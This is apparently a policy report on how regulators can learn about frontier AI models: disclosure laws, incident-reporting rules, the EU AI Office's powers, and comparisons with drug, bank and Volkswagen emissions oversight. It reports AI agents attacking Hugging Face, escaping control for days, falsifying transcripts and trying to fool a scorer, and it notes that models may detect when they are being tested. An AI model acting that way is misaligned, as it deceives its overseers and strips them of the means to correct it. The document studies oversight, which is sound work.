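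Good analysis can still sometimes narrow the list. Epoch's fourth measure came from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and progress there had not sped up. One explanation is that reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. This is only a hint, but Epoch needed no more access than any customer has to find it.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

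Tests of released models miss the models that companies use only internally. Companies use their newest models internally before the public can try them, and they never release some models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an internal research model, which no test of OpenAI's public models would have examined.

The size of the gap between internal and public models is disputed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, which is a lot of sources for a claim like this. But the report doesn't quantify the gap, and people who are alarmed may be more willing to talk to a journalist.

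Some of the companies' published results also show a gap between their internal and public models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model that is better at prediction than GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest public model on the chart. It is hard to tell from these examples how many months ahead the internal models are or how dangerous they are.

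The only numerical estimate from outside is much smaller. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw a chart of capability scores from METR's report on Anthropic. Two unreleased models on the chart have the same dates as public models, and dprkay takes them to be different checkpoints of those models. Their scores differ from the public ones by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year.

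The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. If dprkay is right about the checkpoints, the comparison shows how much a model changed between two versions, while Axios's sources were talking about models that the public has never had in any form. A small difference between checkpoints means that tests of a newly released model probably apply fairly well to its internal versions, but it provides almost no information about the next model.

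The same delay also leaves outsiders further behind when progress is faster. At OpenAI's earlier pace, a six-month delay would have meant a gap of about 0.011 in loss by the time the public saw the model. At the pace since February 2026, the gap would be about 0.078. Outsiders who test every public model on its release day would therefore have a more outdated picture of the company than they had two years ago, even if the company waited no longer to release its models.

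The delay could also become permanent. According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The public might then see these models' work in products or published proofs, but nobody outside the companies could query them. A thousand AI testers could still measure older or weaker models very accurately, but not the models a regulator most needed to understand.

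## Mandatory disclosures and what software can read from them

Developers must now tell governments a little about the internal models that outsiders cannot test. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its strictest duties apply to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain nearly the same duty and take effect on 1 January 2027. Regulators receive these filings without having to ask, but the filings only have to include what the form requires.

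The three state laws share most of their wording: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California also has AB 2013, which covers the training data of generative AI. The EU requires a training-data summary, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes, and reports of serious incidents.

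| Filing | What the developer must supply | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework (three states, public) | Its approach to ten topics, such as danger thresholds and the security of unreleased weights | Any required threshold |
| Transparency report on a new model (three states, public) | Release date, languages and intended uses; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments and their results | The full results and a list of all tests run |
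| Internal-use summary (three states, confidential) | A summary of any risk assessment | The assessment itself, and everything if the developer made none |
| Incident report (three states, confidential) | The date, why the incident qualifies and a short description | Logs, causes, and how and when the developer noticed |
| Dataset summary (AB 2013, public) | Sources, rough size, and whether the data include personal or copyrighted material | The data, and any standard format |
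| Training-data summary (EU, public) | Large public datasets, names of web crawlers, collection periods and the top 10% of scraped domains | The other 90% of domains and exact sizes |
| Serious-incident report (EU) | The incident and the measures taken | A clear threshold for "serious" |

The state laws standardise disclosure less than their wording suggests. SB 53's preamble calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but a developer can comply by putting the required information anywhere in its system card, the document that companies publish with a new model. The Illinois law calls for risk summaries in a "machine-readable format" without defining the term, and AI systems can already read an ordinary PDF. New York may end up with the most useful form, because its new state office can prescribe the format of the current disclosure statement that large developers need to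 operate there. The statute lists mainly names, addresses and owners, but the office can require more information. Developers also have to pay the office's costs, which should help with the shortage of staff.

The EU summary comes closest to structured disclosure, meaning information filed in a fixed format that software can read and compare. Its template is a six-page Word document (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

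### What a fixed format adds

The format of a system card matters even if an AI system can read all 200 pages in seconds, because two companies can use the same word for different things. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task.

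Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 such tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25. It scores 65% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 53% if the tester leaves them out. An AI comparing two companies' scores could report a 25-point difference between identical models. A form with separate boxes for completed, failed and refused tasks would prevent this and would take the developer about a minute to fill in.

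Fixed fields also make changes easier to spot. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish any material change to its safety framework, with a justification. A simple program can save the public page every day and list every edit, though someone still has to judge which edits are material. The quarterly summaries are harder to compare. If a test appears in three summaries but not the fourth, the developer may have dropped the test or just written a shorter summary. With a fixed list of tests, the regulator would see an empty box and could ask about it.

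A regulator might also compare what the same developer told different states. New York's law lets its office pass internal-use summaries to other governments. The sharing clause in California's law covers incident reports and reports from employees but does not mention these summaries. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticises such restrictions because these filings may contain the earliest signs of trouble, and a state agency may not be able to act on them by itself.

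The most valuable contradictions are between a filing and a record the developer does not control. In the EU summary, developers have to name their web crawlers and state when they collected data. Website operators usually have logs of crawler visits. If a developer states that collection ended in March but hundreds of sites logged visits from the same crawler in June, a regulator has reason to ask for an explanation, although the developer may have collected the later pages for another model. AI analysts could make this comparison for thousands of sites.

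If a developer scraped 20 million domains, the list of domains would contain 2 million, far too many for a person to read but easy for software to search. A publisher that found its site on the list would know immediately that it had been scraped, but a small publisher that didn't find its site would still not know whether it was among the other 18 million.

Researchers have already studied AI documentation in bulk. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% of models had such a page and that the pages varied widely in structure. Their own checklist for EU summaries has 242 items. An AI system that applied it to 40 summaries with 98% accuracy would make about 190 mistakes, so a person would have to check anything that might lead to a fine. Checking some items, such as whether a date is missing, becomes almost error-free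 once each answer has a fixed place.

### How much the disclosures reveal

Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. The average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition. New questions and newly included companies may explain some of the fall. The 2025 edition came out before SB 53 took effect, so it provides little evidence on whether legal duties work better.

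The early evidence on the EU's training-data summary is discouraging. The duty to publish one has applied to new models since August 2025. For *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. Four passed, and the one for Apertus, a Swiss open model, got top marks throughout. The fifth, for Microsoft's Phi, failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March, even though small open-source teams had.

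In early 2026 the AI Office could not yet impose fines, which can now reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish summaries of their training data. The office would not have learned much about the leading models' data by hiring more analysts or improving the template, because it had no summaries to analyse and no power to compel developers to publish them.

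*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why even a published summary may achieve little. It describes three fallacies, each a gap between what a disclosure law is meant to do and what it does.

The first is a **specification gap**, where the law requires something other than what would serve its purpose. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book. AB 2013 requires the developer to say whether its datasets include copyrighted material, and for nearly every large model the answer will be yes. She needs what the paper calls membership access, the ability to submit a text and learn whether it was in the training data. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent the population needs a large random sample of them rather than a description.

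The second, the **enforcement gap**, arises when nobody checks whether companies file or whether their filings are true. American food labels are the paper's main example. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this kind of testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 has even weaker enforcement. It puts no agency in charge, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, while an honest answer about copyrighted data could help someone sue the developer for far more.

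An FDA inspector can at least buy the product and test it. Checking a dataset summary from outside is much harder, and Shen and colleagues conclude that regulators may need the training data itself to verify many of its entries.

The third is an **impact gap**, where accurate information changes nothing. American home buyers receive up to 50 disclosure forms, more than most can understand, and the forms have not stopped predatory lending. Even readers who understand a disclosure may have no better product to choose, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Companies can also comply in ways that make disclosures less useful. After the United States made sesame labelling compulsory, more products listed sesame, because declaring it was safer than having to prove its absence. An AI developer could likewise declare every type of sensitive data.

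Cheap AI labour mostly helps with the third gap. The paper recommends that journalists, academics and nonprofits turn complicated disclosures into something consumers can use, and AI systems can do much of that work. They can also find missing filings quickly. But they can't supply information that the law never required anyone to disclose, and they can rarely check a summary without the underlying data.

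### Was the Hugging Face attack a "critical safety incident"?

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the incident-reporting laws because it was serious, unusual and well documented. Only California's law was in force at the time, but all three states define a critical safety incident the same way. An event qualifies if it meets any of four conditions.

| Condition | Did the attack meet it? |
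| --- | --- |
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, on a scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | No, the harm was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | No; OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
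| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

Arnold and Llerena went through these conditions in July, soon after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. Whether a report was required depends entirely on the fourth condition, which has several parts, and the attack has to meet all of them.

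In July, it was uncertain whether the deception requirement was met, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The METR and Redwood investigators later found that agents had falsified some transcripts and wanted to fool a scorer. A lawyer could still dispute the requirement, since the falsifications were only small tests, but it now looks much more likely to be met.

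The attack also happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had not designed that evaluation to make agents deceive it or attack a real company, so Arnold and Llerena consider this part arguably met.

They find the last part, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. There is a reasonable case that the attack meets it. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both for days before the company noticed. But the definition covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and stealing the answers to a benchmark falls far short of that. A cautious company would probably report the attack, but there is a respectable argument that the statute doesn't require it.

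The timing makes the problem worse, because a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If that period began on 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role, the report would have been due by 4 August, but the investigators didn't discover the falsified transcripts until mid-August. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that a report is supposed to bring out, and the later findings support their objection.

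Even a compulsory report would have contained very little. California's form has four entries: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's public account probably already contained more detail. The state would not have learned from the form how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the attack went unnoticed or whether anything similar had happened before. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

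The EU's rule is broader but vaguer. Companies must report serious incidents without undue delay, but the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a formal report on the attack. Bot Mutiny describes the documents that the AI Office found insufficient as voluntary disclosures. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

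OpenAI filed a report on its agents' use of a German wiki, but a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that it had filed none on a security incident known as RubyGems, which the AI Office already knew about. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the company has also reported an incident that the law may not have required it to report.

This makes the reports hard to compare, whatever their format. If one company reports every doubtful case and another reports only what its lawyers say it must, software that counts reports will rank the more open company as more dangerous. The anonymised totals that California plans to publish every year from 2027 will have the same weakness.

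### Proposals for better forms

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which the state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. This works only if the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and the current definition of those incidents makes that unlikely.

Arnold and Llerena would replace this rule with a broader one. Developers would report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. To limit the burden, a developer could send a brief notice first and a full report after dealing with the emergency. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify, and so would the three intrusions that Anthropic found in July. A broader rule would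 also bring in many trivial reports, but this is a weaker objection than it was when people had to read them all, because AI systems can now do most of the sorting.

They also warn about duties that apply only when a company has assessed a risk. California's internal-use summary is one of these, since the statute requires a summary of "any assessment". The more thoroughly a developer assesses its internal models, the more it has to disclose, and a developer that barely assesses them has almost nothing to disclose. A minimum standard for the assessments would remove this incentive to assess less.

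Safety claims rest on judgement calls, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which most enforcement relies on, are expected to justify some of these decisions, but they can largely choose which ones to describe and in how much detail. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where such choices arise. Developers would have to state what they decided at each point, though the office would not tell them what to decide. The office could then see which choices are common and ask developers who made unusual ones to explain them.

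One of Martino Lena's examples is more worrying than the refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway because it regarded the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Both facts were public, so AI analysts could begin compiling a list of such decisions today from existing system cards. They would need the new form mainly for decisions that companies do not mention.

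Another idea is the audit card, a standard summary of who carried out an evaluation, how, and with what access. Illinois will require something similar. From 2028, large developers there must pay for a yearly independent audit, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit report must name the auditors, disclose conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and the information they reviewed. A regulator could then distinguish an audit based on raw logs from one based on a slide presentation. The auditors are entitled to unredacted material, but the state can demand only a redacted copy of their report. The auditors check whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

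All these proposals are open to the objection that a form records only what the developer enters, and sometimes the developer doesn't know the answer. OpenAI could not have reported the attack at its peak because the company had not noticed it, and Anthropic would have left its January intrusion off any form it filed in July. Requiring developers to state on the form how many records they examined and how they chose them would at least show when a search was limited. Anthropic's July review covered only a tiny fraction of the transcripts the company later searched. A regulator that had seen how many records that review covered and how many existed would have known how much remained unsearched.

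A developer may also know the answer and prefer not to give it. Specific questions make evasion riskier. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company can defend a vague paragraph on those grounds more easily than a wrong number or a false "no". The regulator still needs the underlying records or another witness to discover that an answer is false.

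California's law also allows members of the public to report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could probably have told the state about the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Under the law, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review reports from the public. With AI systems doing the first reading, the office could review every public report and look for incidents that no developer has reported.

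## Studies of drug, bank and car emissions regulators

AI regulation is too new for anyone to have measured how much a company's private information helps a regulator. Researchers have measured this for antidepressants and American banks by comparing what a regulator had in its files with what was public at the time. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a useful third case because outsiders discovered the problem without private information but could not show what caused it.

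### Antidepressant trials

In the United States, a drug company that wants to use a trial to get a drug approved must register the trial with the FDA and state in advance which result will decide whether the drug worked and how it will analyse the data. Afterwards it must report that result and hand over raw data so that the agency's statisticians can check the analysis. Doctors, by contrast, mostly learn about trials from medical journals, which contain only the results that someone chose to submit and an editor accepted.

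In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues compared the FDA's files with the published trial results for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
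| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, looked positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials, or 51%, were positive. All 12 drugs still beat a placebo, but the average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations in the files, compared with 0.41 in the journals. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. They probably also counted as unpublished a few trials that had appeared only in articles covering several trials at once.

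Reading the journals more carefully would not have closed this gap. They presented eleven trials as successes although the FDA had not judged them positive. Nine of these articles omitted the result that the company had named in advance, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favorable one. Readers could not have detected these changes without the original trial plans.

There was nothing to read on the 23 unpublished trials, so an analyst could only look for signs of them in the published ones. The usual tool is a funnel plot, which compares the results of small and large trials. If small trials with poor results go unpublished, the remaining small trials tend to show better results than the large ones. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows no such pattern in its funnel plots of the published trials. The method probably failed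 because the unpublished trials were not unusually small, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153 for the published trials.

A shrewder analyst could still have become suspicious because too many of the published trials were positive. Even if the true effect size had been 0.41, the journals' figure, a trial of 153 patients, half on the drug and half on a placebo, would reach statistical significance only about 70% of the time. About 36 of the 51 published trials should then have been positive, not 48.

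But that calculation can't show which drugs the journals flattered most. In the journals, nefazodone had a benefit of 0.44 and looked better than controlled-release paroxetine, at 0.36. The FDA's files show the reverse, with 0.26 for nefazodone and 0.32 for paroxetine. Suppose an analyst had somehow learned that the journals overstated benefits by about a third on average and scaled every drug down by that much. The two figures would have become 0.33 and 0.27, still in the wrong order. (The differences between the two drugs are small enough to be chance, but the same problem would arise with larger ones.)

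Lack of access was therefore the main limit on doctors and independent researchers, but not on the FDA, which had all the results when it approved the drugs. Even outsiders who asked for the files did not always get everything. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers used freedom of information law to request the FDA's reviews of six antidepressants. The agency did not release the average improvement for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found data for four of them on a drug company's website.

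Once researchers had the files, labour became a constraint again. For eight of the 12 drugs, Turner and colleagues worked from paper copies that other researchers had obtained. They extracted the data twice to catch errors, searched the literature for an article matching each trial, and sent companies certified letters asking whether the missing trials had been published anywhere. An AI system could probably do most of this for every drug whose files are available. There would be many cases to find, since *Reporting bias in medical research* lists examples of selective reporting from 40 medical indications.

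An AI developer that runs five safety tests and reports one pass, as in the earlier example, produces the same kind of record as the journals. The FDA solved this by having a list of the trials before anyone knew the results. A regulator could ask AI developers for a similar list, but would need it much sooner. An antidepressant approved in the 1990s was still the same drug in 2008, so doctors could still use the findings. A study of AI models that took as long would mostly describe models no longer in use.

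Companies give the FDA their files because they want permission to sell their drugs. A similar rule for AI would miss any model that a company keeps for its own use, because the company would never apply to sell it.

### Bank examinations

American bank regulators have had both public and private information for decades. Every quarter each bank files a standard set of accounts, known as a call report. Examiners also visit the bank and judge the quality of individual loans and how well the bank controls its risks. They then give it a confidential rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (very likely to fail soon). The rating is called CAMEL after the five things it covers: capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity. Anthropic has likened the embedded evaluators it hosts to bank examiners.

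In *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998) measured what examiners' visits add. They predicted the ratings of 1,079 banks from seven figures based on the banks' accounts, such as profits and overdue loans, and were right 79% of the time. They treated the difference between the actual and expected ratings as the examiners' private information, then checked whether it could forecast the risk premium, the extra interest that investors demand for holding the bonds of a bank's parent company.

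Bad news from an examination in the previous four months predicted a rise in the premium over periods of up to nine months. Good news did not predict a change in the premium, perhaps because managers had already announced it. The effect of bad news was fairly large. Within a single quarter, an increase of one standard deviation in bad news was associated with a rise of 0.28 percentage points in the premium, or about 13% of its average level.

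This is some of the best evidence from any industry that analysis of public information has limits. The 61 parent companies in the study were large, and professional investors with their own money at stake followed them closely. Working from the public record, these investors still needed months to learn some of what the examiners already knew. *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (DeYoung and colleagues, 2001), the final version of the study, also found that bond prices reflected the action that regulators were likely to take.

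Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000), in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, found that regulators' assessments of large banking companies generally predicted future performance less accurately than stock or bond prices did, unless the assessments came from a recent inspection. Regulators and bond rating agencies each had some information that would have helped the other.

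In the late 1980s, many American banks went several years without an examination. Cole and Gunther used this period to test how quickly ratings go out of date in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (1995). They studied 9,880 banks, of which 244 failed between April 1988 and March 1990. They ranked the banks once by their latest rating and once by a simple statistical model that used seven figures from their end-of-1987 accounts. The table shows the share of failures among the worst 10% of banks on each ranking.

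| Date of the bank's latest rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters of 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters of 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any time in 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Fresh ratings predicted failures slightly better than the accounts did, and ratings more than two quarters old predicted them clearly worse. Among all 9,880 banks, the worst tenth by accounts included about 215 of the 244 that failed, while the worst tenth by ratings included about 181. Cole and Gunther (1998) also found in a later paper, *Predicting Bank Failures*, that ratings become noticeably less informative from the second or third quarter onwards.

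The comparison is a little unfair to the examiners. A rating has only five grades, and regulators never meant it to predict failure. Banks that seemed sound also got less frequent examinations, so the banks that failed with old ratings may have been mostly ones whose problems started after the last visit.

A bank's previous rating can help predict its new one even if it is a poor forecast by itself. Beverly Hirtle and Jose Lopez, writing in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Economic Policy Review* (1999), used more than 49,000 examinations from 1989 to 1995 to test whether the previous rating improves predictions based on the bank's current accounts. For examinations in 1990, a model based on the accounts alone predicted the new rating correctly about 67% of the time. Adding the previous rating raised this to about 75% when it was no more than 18 months old. When it was older, both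 models were right only about 40% of the time.

Over the whole period, a previous rating stopped being useful after 18 months to three years, or after nine to 18 months for banks already in trouble. Ratings went out of date faster when the whole industry was under stress. Hirtle and Lopez point out that these figures are upper limits on the time between examinations, because a sensible regulator would return before its information became worthless.

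Banks' accounts are as reliable as they are partly because examiners check them, so these studies don't show that a regulator with good software could mostly do without visits. Cole and Gunther explain that examiners make banks write off bad loans, and that these losses then appear in the next call report. Some of the model's success therefore comes from the examiners' work. If the visits stopped, the accounts would probably become less reliable, and the model could not detect the change.

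Bank regulators already had the right to examine banks, so their main limit was often staff. During the early and middle 1980s, they cut their examination staffs and examined banks less often, especially small ones. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later concluded that the cuts had made it harder to detect problems early enough to act. In 1991 Congress required yearly examinations for most banks. If AI had helped examiners read every loan file, regulators might have been able to keep up the old schedule with fewer people.

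The success of the accounts model is harder to repeat in AI. Cole and Gunther write that such a model usually needs data on 50 to 100 failures, and note that only 11 American banks failed in 1994. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and none has yet had the kind of catastrophe that regulators most want to predict. Banks also calculate their profits and overdue loans by common rules, while AI developers do not agree on how to count a refusal in a safety test. Software can still find unusual entries in AI companies' filings, but nobody can yet train it to recognise the filings that come before a disaster.

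Private information about AI probably also goes out of date faster than information about banks. METR's study of how fast AI was improving at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and OpenAI has released successive models a month apart. An examiner who looked at one of those models would soon have to start again. What the examiner learned about the company, such as whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring system, might stay useful for longer. The bank studies can't confirm this, because a rating combines a bank's finances and its management in one number.

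### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with portable equipment that measured their exhaust. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. Regulators normally tested cars in a laboratory on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds.

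The researchers published their results in May 2014. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both cars had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was generally at or below the limit on the road.

Nobody needed Volkswagen's permission to do this. The company had sold cars with the same fault since the 2009 model year, so regulators could have rented one and run the same test years earlier. The main limit on finding the excess emissions was therefore labour, in particular thinking to test cars where their makers did not expect it.

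The tests did not show why the emissions were so high. The BMW's results made it unlikely that the roads or the test equipment were the cause, but the Volkswagens could have had a faulty part or badly adjusted software. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall that it said would fix the problem. In May 2015, California's air regulator started testing the repaired cars and found that their emissions were still too high. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results.

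On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained software that recognised a laboratory test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. The EPA made this public on 18 September in a notice covering about 482,000 cars in the United States, which it said emitted up to 40 times the limit. A few days later, Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

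American rules had already required carmakers to describe any such software when they applied for approval, but Volkswagen had left it out, so regulators could not have found it by analyzing the application. They learned the cause because they could stop Volkswagen from selling its new cars, so the main limit on learning it was arguably power over the company.

Outsiders might have found the cause without that power, because the software was inside every car. In December 2015, the German programmer Felix Domke showed how he had read the code from a Volkswagen engine computer and found the part that detected the test. This took great skill, and he already knew from Volkswagen's admission what to look for. Someone could use cheap AI analysts to search the software of hundreds of car models for the same trick, which would give the analysts the equivalent of white-box access to the cars.

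The Volkswagen case is an encouraging precedent for testing released AI models. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and testers can respond as the West Virginia researchers did, by studying the model under conditions that look like ordinary use. But a tester who finds strange behaviour in a closed model can't inspect its internals to look for the cause. Regulators also had a legal limit for emissions, and Volkswagen could not seriously argue that 35 times that limit was acceptable. Most dangerous AI behaviour has no legal limit, so a developer can dispute whether a result is bad at all.

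Volkswagen made its admission about 16 months after the measurements were published. This was still useful because the affected cars were on the road, and owners could have them repaired or sell them back. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about the same time. An AI regulator that needed 16 months to learn why a model misbehaved might find out after the developer had built several more models in the same way.

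The West Virginia researchers could test the Volkswagens only because the company sold the cars to the public. They could not have rented a prototype that never left the company's test track, and outsiders likewise cannot test AI models that companies use only internally.

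## Legal powers and negotiated access: what regulators have obtained

Among the public bodies that check frontier AI, the EU AI Office has by far the strongest powers to inspect developers. It can demand a model's weights and the same access as the developer's employees. By early December 2026, four months after gaining these powers, it had sent questions and was reading the answers. Researchers from METR and a few similar groups had seen more than any other outsiders. They had no legal powers and relied on the companies to grant them access.

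### What the EU can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission, which includes the AI Office, two main ways to get information. Article 91 lets it require a developer to supply documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets it examine the model itself if the written answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission would probably use Article 91 to request incident logs and Article 92 to request weights.

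The Act gives little detail on what access means. It mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, and other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific, listing weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during use. It also allows "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Together, these provisions amount to white-box access and much outside-the-box access.

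The regulation also makes it harder for a developer to comply in name only. The Commission can set a minimum speed, so a developer can't offer its model on a machine too slow for serious testing. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, which would otherwise let the developer read the test questions and adjust the model's answers to them.

The Commission can use these powers without opening a formal investigation. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law.

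Each access request must specify the components the Commission wants and the deadline. This is fair to developers, but officials can't request a checkpoint they don't know exists. The Commission should probably start with an Article 91 request for a list of the company's models and the kinds of records it keeps. Such a list would reveal few secrets, and without it the Commission would have to guess what else to request.

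The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it could count against the people who know most about frontier developers' internal records, who work for groups such as METR and learned what they know through agreements with the developers. The rule doesn't exclude them automatically. If the Commission applies it strictly, though, it will have to choose mostly among people who have never done this work.

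### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about their stricter duties, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could tell it which records to ask for, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

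The Commission's questions about the summer's incidents became public in October. According to a spokesperson's comments summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

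A company can only count the incidents it has found, so the Commission also needs to know how many records each company searched and how it searched them.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Taken literally, this means the Commission had not ordered Article 92 access at either company. There was no public sign of such an order against any other developer.

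METR and Redwood, by contrast, were reading transcripts at OpenAI 16 days after Hugging Face cut off the intruders. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Commission had no enforcement powers until August and its decisions must stand up in court. Before it can fine a developer, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings and let the company's outside lawyers and technical experts see the file. The investigators at OpenAI had no such duties and could leave a question open, but unlike the Commission, they could not fine anyone for a misleading answer.

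The Commission may have decided not to order access because the written answers were good enough, because its lawyers doubted that the Act covers the incidents, or because the office lacked people who could use the access. Only the last reason would mean that a shortage of skilled labour was what limited the Commission, and its public statements don't establish which of these reasons applied.

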